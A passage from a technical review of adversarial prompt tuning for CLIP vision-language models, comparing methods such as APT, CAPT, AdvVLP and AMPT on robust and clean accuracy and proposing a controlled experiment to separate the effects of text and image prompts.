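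Adding prompts improves robustness more than lengthening a single prompt. On five datasets, Zhao and colleagues compared two prompts of 16 vectors with one of 32, and four prompts of 16 vectors with one of 64. The multiple shorter prompts were more robust by 3.88 and 4.34 points, respectively. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to long prompts being harder to optimize. Going from two prompts to four added only 0.34 points, so most of the benefit came from adding the second prompt.

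The AMPT paper also includes a theorem that the router's weights give a lower expected error than equal weights. The theorem compares weighted averages of the prompts' separate errors, but AMPT averages the class vectors before classifying, so the theorem doesn't directly describe it. In an ablation on Caltech101, adding the router to an equal-weight mixture raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

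### Depth, loss and training length

The two main comparisons differ in more than which encoders are prompted. The table lists the differences for 16 images per class. The counts of trained values follow from ViT-B/32's token sizes.

| | AdvTP | AdvVLP | APT, shared context | CAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Plain CLIP | Plain CLIP | TeCoA | TeCoA |
| Tokens per prompted layer | 16 text | 2 text, 2 image | 16 text | 16 text, 16 image |
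| Layers with their own tokens | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Trained values | 8,192 | 23,040 | 8,192 | 184,320 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, attacked images | Cross-entropy, attacked images | Cross-entropy, attacked images | Clean cross-entropy plus consistency |
| Epochs | 200 | 10 | 200 (ImageNet 50) | 200 (ImageNet 50) |

On plain CLIP, AdvVLP beats AdvTP by 24 points. The loss can't explain this gap because both methods use the same one. The size of the text prompt can't either, because AdvVLP's text half has 9,216 trained values, only slightly more than AdvTP has. Training length probably doesn't explain the gap, since AdvTP trained for 20 times as many epochs. AdvTP may have overfitted, but its clean accuracy on the test images is slightly higher than AdvVLP's.

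Depth is harder to rule out because AdvTP adds tokens only at the input, and Zhou and colleagues' depth test showed that joint prompts lose most of their robustness when they cover few layers. But a deeper text prompt would still change only the class vectors. If the geometric argument is right, most of the benefit of depth in a joint prompt comes from prompting the image encoder.

On the robust backbone, CAPT and APT use the same training length and data, but CAPT has more than 20 times as many trained parameters and a different loss. Yang and colleagues' ablation on StanfordCars includes a joint prompt trained with APT's loss, which reached 44.35% clean and 36.70% robust accuracy. They do not state the budget for this ablation, and what the result implies depends entirely on it.

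At a perturbation budget of 1/255, APT has 60.23% clean and 36.87% robust accuracy on the same dataset. If the ablation used that budget, adding image tokens did not improve robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, and CAPT's advantage there would come from its loss function. If the ablation instead used 4/255, where APT's robust accuracy is 7.82%, the joint prompt raised robust accuracy by 29 points with the same loss function.

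CAPT outperforms APT even without guidance from frozen CLIP. After training on ImageNet at 4/255, it averages 17.92% robust accuracy over all eleven datasets without that guidance, compared with 12.14% for APT. The rest of CAPT's loss function remains a possible cause of its lead.

### The experiment that would settle it

A clean test would train three deep prompts, one in the text encoder, one in the image encoder and one in both. Everything else would stay the same, including the layers, training images, attack and loss, except the learning rate, which would need tuning for each prompt because a poor choice can make training fail. In ViT-B/32, three text tokens have as many trained values as two image tokens, so the experimenter could match prompt sizes exactly. The experimenter would run all three prompts on plain and robust encoders, once with cross-entropy on attacked images and once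 with a consistency loss, to separate the effects that existing comparisons mix together.

Parts of this experiment have been run on plain CLIP. In two sets of tests with ViT-B/16, text-only prompts scored about 4% under PGD, and deep image tokens alone scored at least 16 points higher. Adding text tokens to the image tokens gained about three more points in Luo and colleagues' tests and nothing in Zhang and colleagues'. NAP-Tuning's ablations don't vary which encoder has the prompts.

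A joint prompt on plain CLIP therefore beats a text prompt mainly because it also prompts the image encoder. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because AdvPT, the text prompt in Zhang and colleagues' tests, is trained differently from the other prompts, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the measured difference were off by a good deal.

For robust backbones, the most important comparison is missing. The only image prompt Yang and colleagues tested was the pixel border, so we can't tell from their results whether CAPT needs its text tokens. Zhao and colleagues tested only text prompts. They left out FAP and APD because AMPT could be combined with such methods, but they didn't report a combined version.

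### Does the ranking hold in other papers?

Two papers report nearly the same accuracy for APT. For shared-context APT with 16 images per class at 4/255, Yang and colleagues report averages of 51.1% clean and 20.2% robust accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues report 51.06% and 20.26%. The two papers' results for class-specific APT with all the data also agree to within a tenth of a point. CAPT's lead is therefore unlikely to come from a badly trained baseline. Neither paper provides a similar check on CAPT's own results.

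In *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues adapt CLIP with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. They compare their method with APT, AdvVLP, AdvMaPLe and FAP on eight datasets with 16 images per class. They took the results for these prompt methods from the paper that introduced ER-APT, another prompt method, so their comparison doesn't independently confirm the ranking. Their main experiments leave out prompt methods because they regard prompt tuning as a separate approach that could be combined with LoRA.

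*Learning What Not to Learn* is more useful because it tested both APT and FAP on TeCoA encoders and proposed neither. On classes absent from training, FAP was more robust than APT by about 12 points at 1/255 and 5 points at 4/255. But FAP barely beat hand-written prompts, so most of its lead comes from APT doing worse than those prompts. FAP may have avoided that loss partly because it trained for far fewer epochs.

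This damage can be severe when prompts learned on a small dataset are transferred to others. Zhao and colleagues trained APT and AMPT on all of Caltech101 and tested them on nine other datasets at 4/255. APT averaged 14.75% clean and 3.39% robust accuracy, and AMPT averaged 18.39% and 4.89%. Hand-written text averages 27.4% and 6.7% on the same nine datasets, so both methods did worse than no training.

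Training on ImageNet avoids this problem. In Yang and colleagues' cross-dataset test, with 100 images per class at 4/255, APT averaged 12.1% robust accuracy on the other ten datasets, slightly above the 10.3% for hand-written text. CAPT averaged 19.7% and beat APT on every dataset except EuroSAT, where CAPT scored 1.98% and APT scored 11.20%, which is itself close to chance.
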